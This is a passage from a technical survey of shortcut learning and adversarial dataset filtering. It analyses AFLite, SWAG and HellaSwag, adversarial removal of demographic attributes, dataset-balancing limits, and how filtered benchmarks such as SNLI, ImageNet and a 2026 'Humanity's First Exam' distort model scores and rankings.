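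### What the mutual-information readings measure

Li and colleagues also estimated I(Z;A), the information about sex in the features of a hair-colour classifier, for the extreme version of CelebA. About a quarter of the people in that training set are women, so the entropy of sex is 0.57 nats, which is the most information the features could contain about it. The estimate was 0.57 nats with ordinary training, 0.55 with the plain filter, 0.47 when the filter had also trained on the FFHQ faces and 0.45 with generated faces. The ordinary classifier's features therefore identify sex completely, and the best filter leaves almost four fifths of that information.

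These readings are hard to interpret because, in this training set, every woman is blond and no man is. The two labels carry the same information, so I(Z;A) equals I(Z;Y). A classifier that looked only at hair and fitted the training labels perfectly would also have a reading of 0.57. The fall to 0.45 could mean the classifier makes less use of jawlines, but it also means its features reveal less about the hair labels. Accuracy on bias-conflicting photographs is better evidence, because the two explanations predict different results there.

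The training sets with some bias-conflicting photographs are more informative. On these, the readings average about 0.43 nats across the range of bias strengths for ordinary training, 0.31 for the plain filter and 0.29 for the filter with extra faces. *Learning from Failure*, which uses no labels for sex, also averages about 0.31.

The true mutual information may be higher than all of these estimates, because they come from a network, T, like the one in the filter's mutual information loss, and miss whatever T fails to detect. Suppose the features are two numbers, each +1 or −1. The first is a coin toss, and the second equals the first for women and is its opposite for men. Neither number predicts sex by itself, but their product predicts it perfectly, so the true mutual information is 0.69 nats if half of the people are women. If T could only score the two numbers separately and add the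 scores, its estimate would be zero.

A real network can learn to multiply, but T will miss other patterns if it is too small or stops training too early. The problem is worse while the filter is training, because its encoder learns to lower T's estimate. The encoder can do this by discarding information about sex or by storing it in a form that T misses. T's estimate can also be too high when there is too little data, because T may memorise individual pairings.

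### The hypothesis alone on filtered SNLI

A partial-input baseline tests whether SNLI's hypotheses alone can predict the labels. Le Bras and colleagues trained classifiers on the hypotheses without the premises, using all of SNLI, a random 92,000 examples, or the 92,000 that AFLite kept for its hard benchmark. They tested each classifier on held-out data of the same kind. Another classifier used only the statistical association between words and labels.

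| Classifier | All of SNLI | Random 92,000 | AFLite's 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| BERT, hypothesis only | 71.5% | 70.1% | 48.4% |
| Word associations | 54.5% | 52.0% | 41.9% |

If the three labels were equally common, chance would be 33.3%, and RoBERTa's lead over chance would have shrunk from 38.7 points to 15.2. The remaining shortcut is probably weaker than that, because the filtered data contain many more neutral pairs than contradictions. If 45% of the pairs were neutral, for example, a classifier that always answered "neutral" would score 45%, and RoBERTa's lead over it would be only 3.5 points.

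AFLite clearly weakened the hypothesis shortcut, but it also reduced how much RoBERTa gained from reading the premise. On the random subset, RoBERTa scored 88.3% with both sentences, 17.9 points higher than with the hypothesis alone. On AFLite's subset it scored 62.6% with both, a gain of only 14.1 points. A filter that removed only hypothesis shortcuts should have left this gain at least as large. The smaller gain suggests that AFLite also deleted many pairs that RoBERTa had solved by comparing the sentences.

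Results on other datasets vary. Hypothesis-only accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 60.3% to 44.4%. On QNLI, the accuracy of a classifier given the candidate sentence without the question fell only from 63.9% to 59.4%. If QNLI's two labels stayed equally common, chance accuracy was 50%, and about two thirds of the classifier's advantage over chance remained.

### Two earlier warnings from research on text

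Research on text had already shown how a shortcut can seem to disappear. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment of an emoji the tweet's author had used or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They wanted the network's encoding of a tweet to reveal nothing about its author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and choice of words.

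Elazar and Goldberg trained an adversary to predict the trait from the encoding, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. They connected the two with a gradient-reversal layer, which passes the encoding forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the encoder is updated in the direction that makes the trait harder for the adversary to predict.

The adversary soon did no better than chance (50%). Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, but the new classifier's was 56.0%. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy in all four settings.

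| Task | Trait | Without adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The column without adversarial training also shows that unlinking a trait from the target label does not erase it from the encodings. Each trait was equally common under both target labels, so the trait alone did not help predict the label, yet the networks' encodings still contained information about it.

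The adversary probably failed because it had to adapt to an encoder that changed with every update, while the new classifier could train on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg found that rarer words tended to appear in the tweets for which the new classifiers most consistently identified the author's race. They suggest that such words did not appear often enough in training for the encoder to learn to hide them. The new classifier did even better, at 59.7%, on tweets that the encoder had not been trained on.

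They then tried larger adversaries, heavier weights on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could no longer learn the main task. No method eliminated the leak in every setting.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two ways of removing gender bias from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The standard measure of bias was how far a word's embedding pointed along the direction from "she" to "he". One method, from 2016, set this measure to zero for every word that is not inherently gendered. The other trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single coordinate, which users could then drop.

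By the standard measure, both methods reduced gender bias in the word embeddings, but words that had been close to each other mostly stayed close. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still included "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest original male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias, then used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without labels. The share of words whose cluster matched their original bias fell from 99.9% to 92.5% after the first method and from 100% to 85.6% after the second. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy in identifying the original bias fell from 98.25% to 88.88% after the first method and from 98.65% to 96.53% after the second.

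Both studies show that a filter can pass the test it was built around while leaving the information in place.

Some researchers later began testing with a newly trained classifier, as Li and colleagues did for sex. Others have looked for guarantees. LEACE, a method from 2023, changes embeddings so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen feature. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers like the one Gonen and Goldberg used, and the change can reduce accuracy. In one recent test, it lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points.

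### Whether a dataset can be free of shortcuts

Those studies tried to erase one known trait, whereas AFLite is meant to remove any shortcut. Some researchers doubt that this is possible or even desirable.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) defines a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label, so p(y|x) is the same for every label y, whatever the feature x. In a film review, for example, "amazing" should not be evidence of a positive verdict, because it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. The paper regards every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious if the aim is to test whether a machine understands language.

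People cannot easily write such data. Suppose that reviews with "amazing" would be positive and negative equally often, but that writers discard a share r of the negative ones they think of. For every positive review kept, they keep 1 − r negative ones, so the positive share is

1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.2, this comes to 55.6%. Collecting more reviews the same way does not bring this figure closer to 50%, but it does make the bias easier to detect. The z statistic, which Wu and colleagues later used for z-filtering, is 1.1 if the word appears 100 times and 11.1 if it appears 10,000 times. A larger dataset therefore contains more statistically significant artifacts.

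Gardner and colleagues found far more words linked to a label in SNLI than earlier studies had, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which point to "neutral". Such weak links do affect models. When the team gave a model trained on SNLI only a single word, it assigned entailment a probability 14.7 points higher for words strongly linked to that label than for weakly linked words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The effect on real sentence pairs may be smaller, because one-word inputs are unnatural.

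Balancing every word would not be enough either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows this with four training phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

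Balancing pairs of words as well, the obvious remedy, would leave nothing to learn from these phrases, because the pairs carry all the meaning and "very good" would be negative half the time. In general, a dataset that balances every combination of words up to the length of its longest text contains no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the real ones. They expect filters built on ever stronger models to push datasets towards having no signal, which is consistent with the premise being less useful in AFLite's filtered version of SNLI.

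They also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader should assume this unless the text says otherwise. A model wouldn't learn that assumption from a dataset in which gifts pleased and annoyed people equally often.

There are good replies to both arguments. The impossibility result is about removing every correlation, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some of them and improve generalisation. A filter can be useful if it weakens the few shortcuts that cause most of the errors. The small subsets that Fazla and Hashemi selected are an example. As for useful knowledge, a balanced dataset can still teach facts in context. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's example, a model learns who was president in 2022 without learning a default answer for questions that give no year, but they object that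 most text leaves out such context.

The definition of a competency problem is also stricter than many uses require. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a system meant only to sort film reviews accurately should use the word "amazing" as a cue.

### Which correlations a model uses

If no dataset can be free of correlations, it makes sense to find out which ones a model relies on. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for text. They gave a language model 5,000 MultiNLI pairs without labels and asked for surface patterns, each written as a short program that can check any pair for the pattern. It proposed 625. After removing duplicates, faulty programs and patterns without a reliable statistical link to a label, they kept ten.

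Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI, used these patterns. One language model edited each pair to remove the pattern but keep the correct label, and a second checked the result. If a classifier relies on negation to detect contradictions, removing the negation while preserving the contradiction should lower the probability it assigns to "contradiction". They counted a pattern as used if the average fall in probability was statistically significant and larger than three percentage points.

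By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of the patterns. An odds ratio of 10 means the odds of the label are ten times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
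| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

According to the test, the pattern with the highest odds ratio is the only one that neither model used. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a model will use it. But the average drop for that pattern was as large as for some that passed the test, and it occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few pairs to reach significance. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is stronger evidence. Both trained on the same data, but for three patterns that BERT used, RoBERTa's drops were below three points with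 every random seed.

Film reviews gave a different result. Words such as "brilliant" and "stupid" had odds ratios of about 5 on average, but none of the 13 word patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test counted as used by a classifier. They had expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the task is about. The edits also had to preserve the sentiment, so an edited review would usually still contain other words of praise or criticism. The test can therefore show that a classifier doesn't depend on one list of words, but not that it understands sarcasm.

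Editing a sentence to remove a pattern can also change other things in it, and when several patterns occurred together, the language model removed them all at once. Each drop is therefore an upper limit on the effect of one pattern. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

### Retraining only the last layer

A model can stop using a shortcut even if the data still contain it. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Last layer re-training is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations* (2022) that ordinary networks often learn the right features alongside the shortcut but give the shortcut too much weight. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, freezes the network except for its last layer and retrains that layer on data with equal numbers of examples from every group.

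Retraining only a model's last layer leaves the shortcut completely recoverable from the frozen features. The method needs a smaller balanced dataset, but the original training data doesn't have to be filtered. Its strong result on Waterbirds suggests that filtering a whole dataset is often unnecessary.

The balanced set normally requires group labels, but UNMASK's programs can supply them. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on CivilComments by retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by nine of the patterns. Worst-group accuracy rose from 58.97% to 71.84%, compared with a published figure of 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. For RoBERTa, with ten patterns, it rose from 55.66% to 72.12%.

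On MultiNLI, retraining only the last layer left RoBERTa's performance about the same and lowered BERT's score on the ordinary test set by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Methods that retrained the whole network did better on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer cannot separate sentence-structure shortcuts that are spread across three labels. Changing the weights on the network's existing features also would not help if it never learned to distinguish "the actor paid the judge" from "the judge paid the actor".

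### Why removing sex need not make a decision fair

Completely erasing a protected attribute would satisfy only one definition of fairness. Li and colleagues aim for demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give each answer equally often for every group. In CelebA, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so a perfect hair-colour classifier would violate parity. If a classifier called the same share of both groups blond, its error rates for women and men would add up to at least 22.2 percentage points.

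Parity matters little for hair colour, but the same arithmetic applies to loans and medical diagnoses. Li and colleagues cite a proof that several other reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. They also note that removing an attribute does not always make a decision fairer, because it may sometimes be desirable to favour a particular group, and doing so requires knowing who belongs to it.

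An input-level filter also leaves the target labels unchanged. Elazar and Goldberg describe a set of CVs in which women are underrepresented among the people labelled suitable for management because of social biases. Hiding each applicant's sex would stop a classifier from using it directly. But if the labellers had undervalued applicants with career breaks, the classifier could learn to do the same, which would disadvantage women if they had taken more breaks than men.

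Weakening the link between a group and a label can also replace one kind of error with another. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava tried a method that trains the main model alongside a simple one that receives only the listed patterns. They compared UNMASK's patterns, many of which mention identities, with a list of insults chosen by word statistics. With UNMASK's patterns, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned any of eight identities, such as "black" or "Muslim", but missed more toxic comments that mentioned them.

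## Test sets filtered against a model and what their scores mean

Adversarial filtering began as a way to build tests. Shortcuts let weak models score well on a benchmark, and if every model scores well, people can't use it to tell which is better. A filter makes the test harder by choosing questions, or wrong answer options, that a model handles badly. This also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model will do badly on questions chosen for its failures even if the original test had no shortcuts.

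### SWAG: swapping the wrong answers

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering with a benchmark of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. In one question, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and the model must choose among four endings to a sentence that starts with "She". The right ending normally comes from the video's next caption ("nervously sets her fingers on the keys"). A language model wrote the wrong endings, such as "smiles with someone as the music plays".

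Using a machine avoids the habits of human writers that spoiled SNLI, but machines have habits too. Zellers and colleagues therefore generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and used a classifier to select among them. The filter keeps nine wrong endings per caption in play and works in rounds:

1. It splits the captions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. It trains a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones.
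3. For each caption in the smaller part, it finds the wrong endings in play that score lower than the real one. These are the easy ones.
4. It swaps two of them for unused endings with higher scores, then starts again with a new split.

Suppose the classifier gives the real piano ending a score of 0.7 and two wrong endings scores of 0.1 and 0.3. The filter might replace the wrong endings with unused ones that score 0.6 and 0.8. The classifier would then get the question wrong, because the 0.8 ending scores higher than the real one.

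The procedure tries to raise the average held-out loss

I = (1/N) × Σ L(i)

where L(i) is the loss on example i of a classifier trained on all the other examples. This is close to AFLite's aim of lowering the representation bias R. Unlike AFLite, the SWAG filter keeps each question and changes its wrong answers, so it needs a large supply of them.

The classifier used to filter SWAG combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as the length of an ending, its individual words and the order of its most common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance during filtering. Crowd workers then checked each question to remove wrong endings that were gibberish or better than the real one.

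The best model at release, ESIM+ELMo, scored 59.2%. People scored 88%, though this figure comes from a majority vote of five workers on only 100 questions and could easily be off by several points.

### How BERT solved it

SWAG came out in August 2018. In October, *BERT* (2018), which introduced the language model of that name, reported a score of 86.3% on it, 27.1 points above ESIM+ELMo's and about as good as the human score.

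In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on altered versions of SWAG and found that it had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. With the full question, BERT scored 86.7% on the validation set. With the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%, although predicting what happens next should require knowing what came before. When the words in each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than ESIM+ELMo had scored on the original questions.

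The problem came largely from the language model that wrote the endings. Zellers and colleagues ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's own language model, however many the filter swapped, but it fell below 30% on endings from GPT, a stronger language model. A filter can only choose from the endings it has, so it can't remove a trace that the classifier can detect in all of them. Selection fails on the extreme version of CelebA for the same reason.

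### HellaSwag

HellaSwag replaced SWAG. GPT generated its wrong endings, and BERT was the classifier used to filter them. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

On WikiHow text, filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, because a longer ending gives the generator more chances to make a mistake that BERT or a person can detect. Zellers and colleagues chose two-sentence endings, which were still hard for BERT, while people identified the correct ending 93.5% of the time.

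On the shorter caption endings, BERT scored 25.5% after filtering, which is chance, but people scored only 60% because the filter had picked endings that were quite plausible. Several rounds of human checking replaced these with endings that workers rated as unrealistic, and human accuracy rose to 94%. Without this step, much of the benchmark's difficulty would have come from questions with no clear answer.

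| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Large | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| People | 88% | 95.6% |

BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model had learned SWAG's style. They are probably right, though HellaSwag's questions were also selected to be hard for BERT. The researchers conclude that benchmarks have to keep changing as models improve, with each new version filtered using the latest models.

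### What the generated endings give away

Models have since come close to human accuracy on HellaSwag, as they did on SWAG, though it took them longer. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested models on its 10,042 validation questions. Qwen 2.5, a freely downloadable model with 32 billion parameters, got about 92% right when it could see all four options. People get 95.6%, which leaves stronger models little room to score higher, but developers still report HellaSwag results.

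Chizhov and colleagues doubt that these scores measure common sense. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to check every question for faults, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators.

| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Grammar or spelling error in the right ending | 24.1% |
| Grammar or spelling error in at least one wrong ending | 68.6% |
| Wrong ending that is implausible whatever the context | 85.1% |
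| More than one acceptable ending | 8.0% |
| Another ending better than the official one | 1.1% |

The first two rows overstate the contrast, because each question has three wrong endings and one right one. If each wrong ending had an independent 24.1% chance of an error, 56% of questions would have at least one wrong ending with an error. The third row is more damaging. One wrong ending recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats, which a reader can reject without knowing the question.

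To see how often models do this, Chizhov and colleagues removed the context and left only the endings. Qwen's score fell from about 92% to 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. Across all the models they tested, 68% of answers stayed the same. A model can use the context and still reach the answer it would have picked without it, so they go too far in arguing that the context plays no decisive role in those cases. Qwen's 22-point drop is better evidence of how much the context helps, though a large part of its score needs no context.

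Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of this, since many of the unchanged answers were wrong. The simpler explanation is that BERT mistook GPT's endings for real ones in 2019, but later models don't. Length also helps models identify some of the right endings. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it was not.

The same team ran its checks on WinoGrande, which AFLite filtered and whose questions people wrote. Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, scored as follows:

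| | Full question | Context removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 25% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 50% |

WinoGrande passes, but AFLite may have contributed little to that result. WinoGrande's options are typically single words such as "trophy" and "suitcase", which give a model nothing to judge without the sentence. Gemma's 58.9% is also a poor guide to what models can do on WinoGrande, since the much older RoBERTa reached 79.1% after training on the benchmark's own questions. Gemma's low score may come from how the test presented the questions.

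### What AFLite did to SNLI and ImageNet

AFLite needs no generator, so it can turn an existing dataset into a harder benchmark. Le Bras and colleagues did this with SNLI, using embeddings from three models to decide which examples to delete. They trained new models on the remaining examples and tested them on held-out examples filtered the same way.

| | All of SNLI | Filtered with word vectors | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
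|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa scores 4.5 points above people on the full dataset but 15.2 points below them on the version filtered with its own embeddings. Even the oldest and weakest filter, based on word vectors, lowers RoBERTa's score by 13.7 points.

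On ImageNet, they kept the 40% of images that were hardest to predict from the embeddings of EfficientNet-B7.

| | All of ImageNet | Random 40% | AFLite's 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.4% | 65.9% | 46.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |

The images AFLite kept were more varied, including a monarch butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses, while the deleted pictures of each species looked much alike. A cocoon is harder to classify than a typical photograph of a monarch butterfly, but that does not make the typical photograph a shortcut.

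RoBERTa's accuracy also fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI. These figures follow the paper's text. Its table swaps the two datasets' figures, almost certainly by mistake. If the table were right, a classifier shown only part of each QNLI example would have scored 44.4% after filtering, which is below chance for a task with two labels. Phang and colleagues also measured RoBERTa on MultiNLI and got 89.6%, close to the text's 90.3%.

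### Lost shortcuts or bad questions

Le Bras and colleagues read these drops as a sign that the original scores were inflated, but some of the drop comes from having less training data. Of the 30 points RoBERTa lost on SNLI, it also lost 4.3 on a random subset of the same size. For EfficientNet-B7, the corresponding figure is 5.6 of the 20.9 points.

The choice of examples accounts for the remaining 25.7 points on SNLI, but those points don't measure shortcuts. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right on a sound test with no shortcuts, keeping only the 100 it got wrong and 100 it got right lowers its score from 90% to 50%. AFLite selects examples less directly, using simple classifiers and held-out predictions, but it has the same tendency.

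Filtering also tends to keep questions with bad labels. The human score on SNLI fell by 10.3 points, which probably understates the problem. Five people labelled each validation example. The label that at least three of them chose became the official answer, and examples without one were dropped. Le Bras and colleagues based human performance on those same five labels. If they counted how often individual annotators agreed with the majority, even three-to-two splits on every example would give a human score of 60%, while a model's score has no such minimum.

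Suppose that annotators were either unanimous or split three to two. The drop from 88.1% to 77.8% would then mean that the share of examples they split on rose from 30% to 56%. These shares are only illustrative because the real data also contain four-to-one splits, but a large share of the filtered benchmark must consist of pairs that people disagree about.

Phang and colleagues found the same thing with many more filters. The stronger the model behind the filter, the less annotators agreed on the remaining examples, while agreement on the examples deleted in the first round was always high. They could not tell whether the examples annotators disagreed on were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Relabelling by Swayamdipta and colleagues and by Stacey and colleagues suggests that many are mislabelled or too ambiguous to label.

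So the 25.7 points cannot be divided neatly. AFLite did weaken a real shortcut in SNLI, since classifiers that read only the hypothesis lost much of their accuracy. But RoBERTa's filtered score of 62.6% measures its accuracy on a mixture of hard pairs and contested ones. It is no better than the original 92.6% as a measure of how well RoBERTa understands inference.

### Whether the filter is unfair to its own model

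Benchmarks exist mainly to compare models, and a filter built on one of those models can distort the comparison. Suppose models A and B each miss 100 questions out of 1,000, and only 20 of those questions are missed by both. Both models score 90% on the full set, but on a test made of the 100 questions that A missed, A scores zero and B scores 80%.

Phang and colleagues measured how serious this is using 18 pretrained language models and four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice common-sense questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They used each model in turn to filter the validation sets with AFLite. They then tested all 18 models, trained on the unfiltered training data, on each filtered set. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

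Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to the next, particularly on SNLI and MultiNLI. No model moved up in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and all but the weakest few, which had little or no room to drop, fell several places.

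The AFLite paper shows the same pattern on SNLI, where the model behind each new filter lost the most points. When Le Bras and colleagues switched the filter from word vectors to BERT, BERT lost 12.9 points, RoBERTa 7.5 and ESIM+ELMo 7.3. When they switched from BERT to RoBERTa, RoBERTa lost 8.8, BERT 4.8 and ESIM+ELMo 2.3.

Tests that people write against a model seem to have the problem too. Annotators wrote the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI against RoBERTa, and Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored well below chance on both, while most other models scored around chance. They draw no firm conclusion because there are so few datasets of this kind.

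Other evidence suggests that filtering does not always put the model used as the filter at a disadvantage. BERT was the classifier that filtered HellaSwag, and it still had the highest score at release. On the filtered ImageNet, the EfficientNets lost between 21 and 26 points and the ResNets between 27 and 32, although the filter was an EfficientNet. In both cases, however, the models also trained on filtered data, which may have helped them adapt. BERT's lead on SWAG was also large enough that it could have lost several points to the filter and still ranked first on HellaSwag.

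Phang and colleagues also offer a milder explanation for the unstable rankings. As a filter gets stronger, every model is close to guessing on more of the remaining questions, so the scores bunch together. On the hardest versions of SNLI and MultiNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where the models had more room for improvement before filtering, the stronger ones still tended to score higher afterward. The unfiltered tests are not much better at separating the best models. On unfiltered MultiNLI, the top six were within 1.2 points of one another.

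Chance does not explain why models do worse on test sets filtered against them, though, because it would sometimes move a model up. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and never using the filtering model's own score to show how hard a test is. They suggest that filtering with several models at once might spread the penalty among them. This would not help with examples that have contested labels, which every filter tended to keep. For those, they suggest asking models to predict how people's answers divide instead of marking one answer as correct.

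### Training on the test set

Brown and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by specifically filtering out questions that a model can answer without seeing the image or video. The usual check is to hide the image from a trained model and measure how well it still answers. This detects answers based on facts learned in training, such as the typical height of a refrigerator, but not patterns in the questions that a model could learn to use.

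They therefore propose that designers "train on the test set" before release. The designer divides the test questions into five parts, trains a text-only language model on the questions and answers in four of them, and tests it on the fifth. This is repeated until each part has been held out once, so every question gets a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. For the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, this took 36 minutes on one graphics card.

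The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, before and after this training. CV-Bench tests basic visual skills, such as judging which object is closer, and VideoMME covers video in general. MMStar's designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without seeing the images.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
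| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains generate their questions from templates, which produces regular patterns. In CV-Bench's depth questions, for instance, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42. The ordinary blind check misses such patterns. Before training, Qwen scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), but training raised its MMStar score by 5.4 points and its VSI-Bench score by 13.6.

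MMMU is the opposite case. Qwen gained almost nothing from training, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o evidently relied on knowledge from pretraining, and a designer looking only for patterns in the test set would have missed this.

The hand-written filters that worked best on VSI-Bench lowered the blind score (the score without the video) of a model trained on similar questions from 44.7 to 32.0. Its score with the video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7, so a larger share of the remaining score depended on seeing it. The gap between scores with and without the video also widened for InternVL3-9B, which uses a language model other than Qwen, from 11.1 to 13.2 points. The gap barely changed for models whose blind scores were already low.

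The pruned benchmark is a different test, because pruning removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released it as a separate benchmark. They did not repeat their check on the pruned version, so it may contain new patterns. Its contents also depend on the choice of classifier, since their language model and their faster classifier picked largely different questions for removal.

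### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) selects easy questions that models still get wrong. A typical question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

Each newly written question was kept only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. This is a much weaker filter than AFLite, because a question that the models answered correctly in 19 of 20 total attempts would qualify. Some questions probably got in by chance. If each model had a random 2% chance of making an error on each attempt, about a third of ordinary questions would pass the filter.

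Each question then received four close variants, with changed names or a rearranged picture, and at least one model had to get each variant wrong at least once. This produced 315 families of five questions. Four people answered the original question in each family without tools, and Kelly and colleagues dropped the 64 families in which fewer than three people were right. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251, for reasons such as ambiguous pictures, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. So nearly half of the families that had passed the human check were faulty, which fits what Phang and colleagues found about the examples that models fail. Kelly and colleagues then removed one variant from each remaining family, leaving 136 families of four, or 544 questions.

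They asked 18 models each question six times. Besides ordinary accuracy on a single try, they report the probability that a model gets a whole family right four times over, 16 correct answers in all:

family score = Π C(c(j), 4) / C(6, 4), multiplied over the four questions j

Here c(j) is the number of correct answers out of six, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of c answers. This is a severe standard. Suppose a model answers three questions in a family correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times. Its accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%, but its family score is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one third.

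| Model | Single try | Whole family, four times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 85.8% on the stricter measure. Kelly and colleagues describe the shortfall from 100% as a lack of reliability, but on average only about half of it comes from questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. The other half comes from questions that the model gets wrong every time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, these questions account for nearly all of the shortfall. Its chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries is 97.9%, and its chance of getting it right all four times is 97.5%. Its results are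 therefore very consistent, and they include about 11 of the 544 questions that it gets wrong every time.

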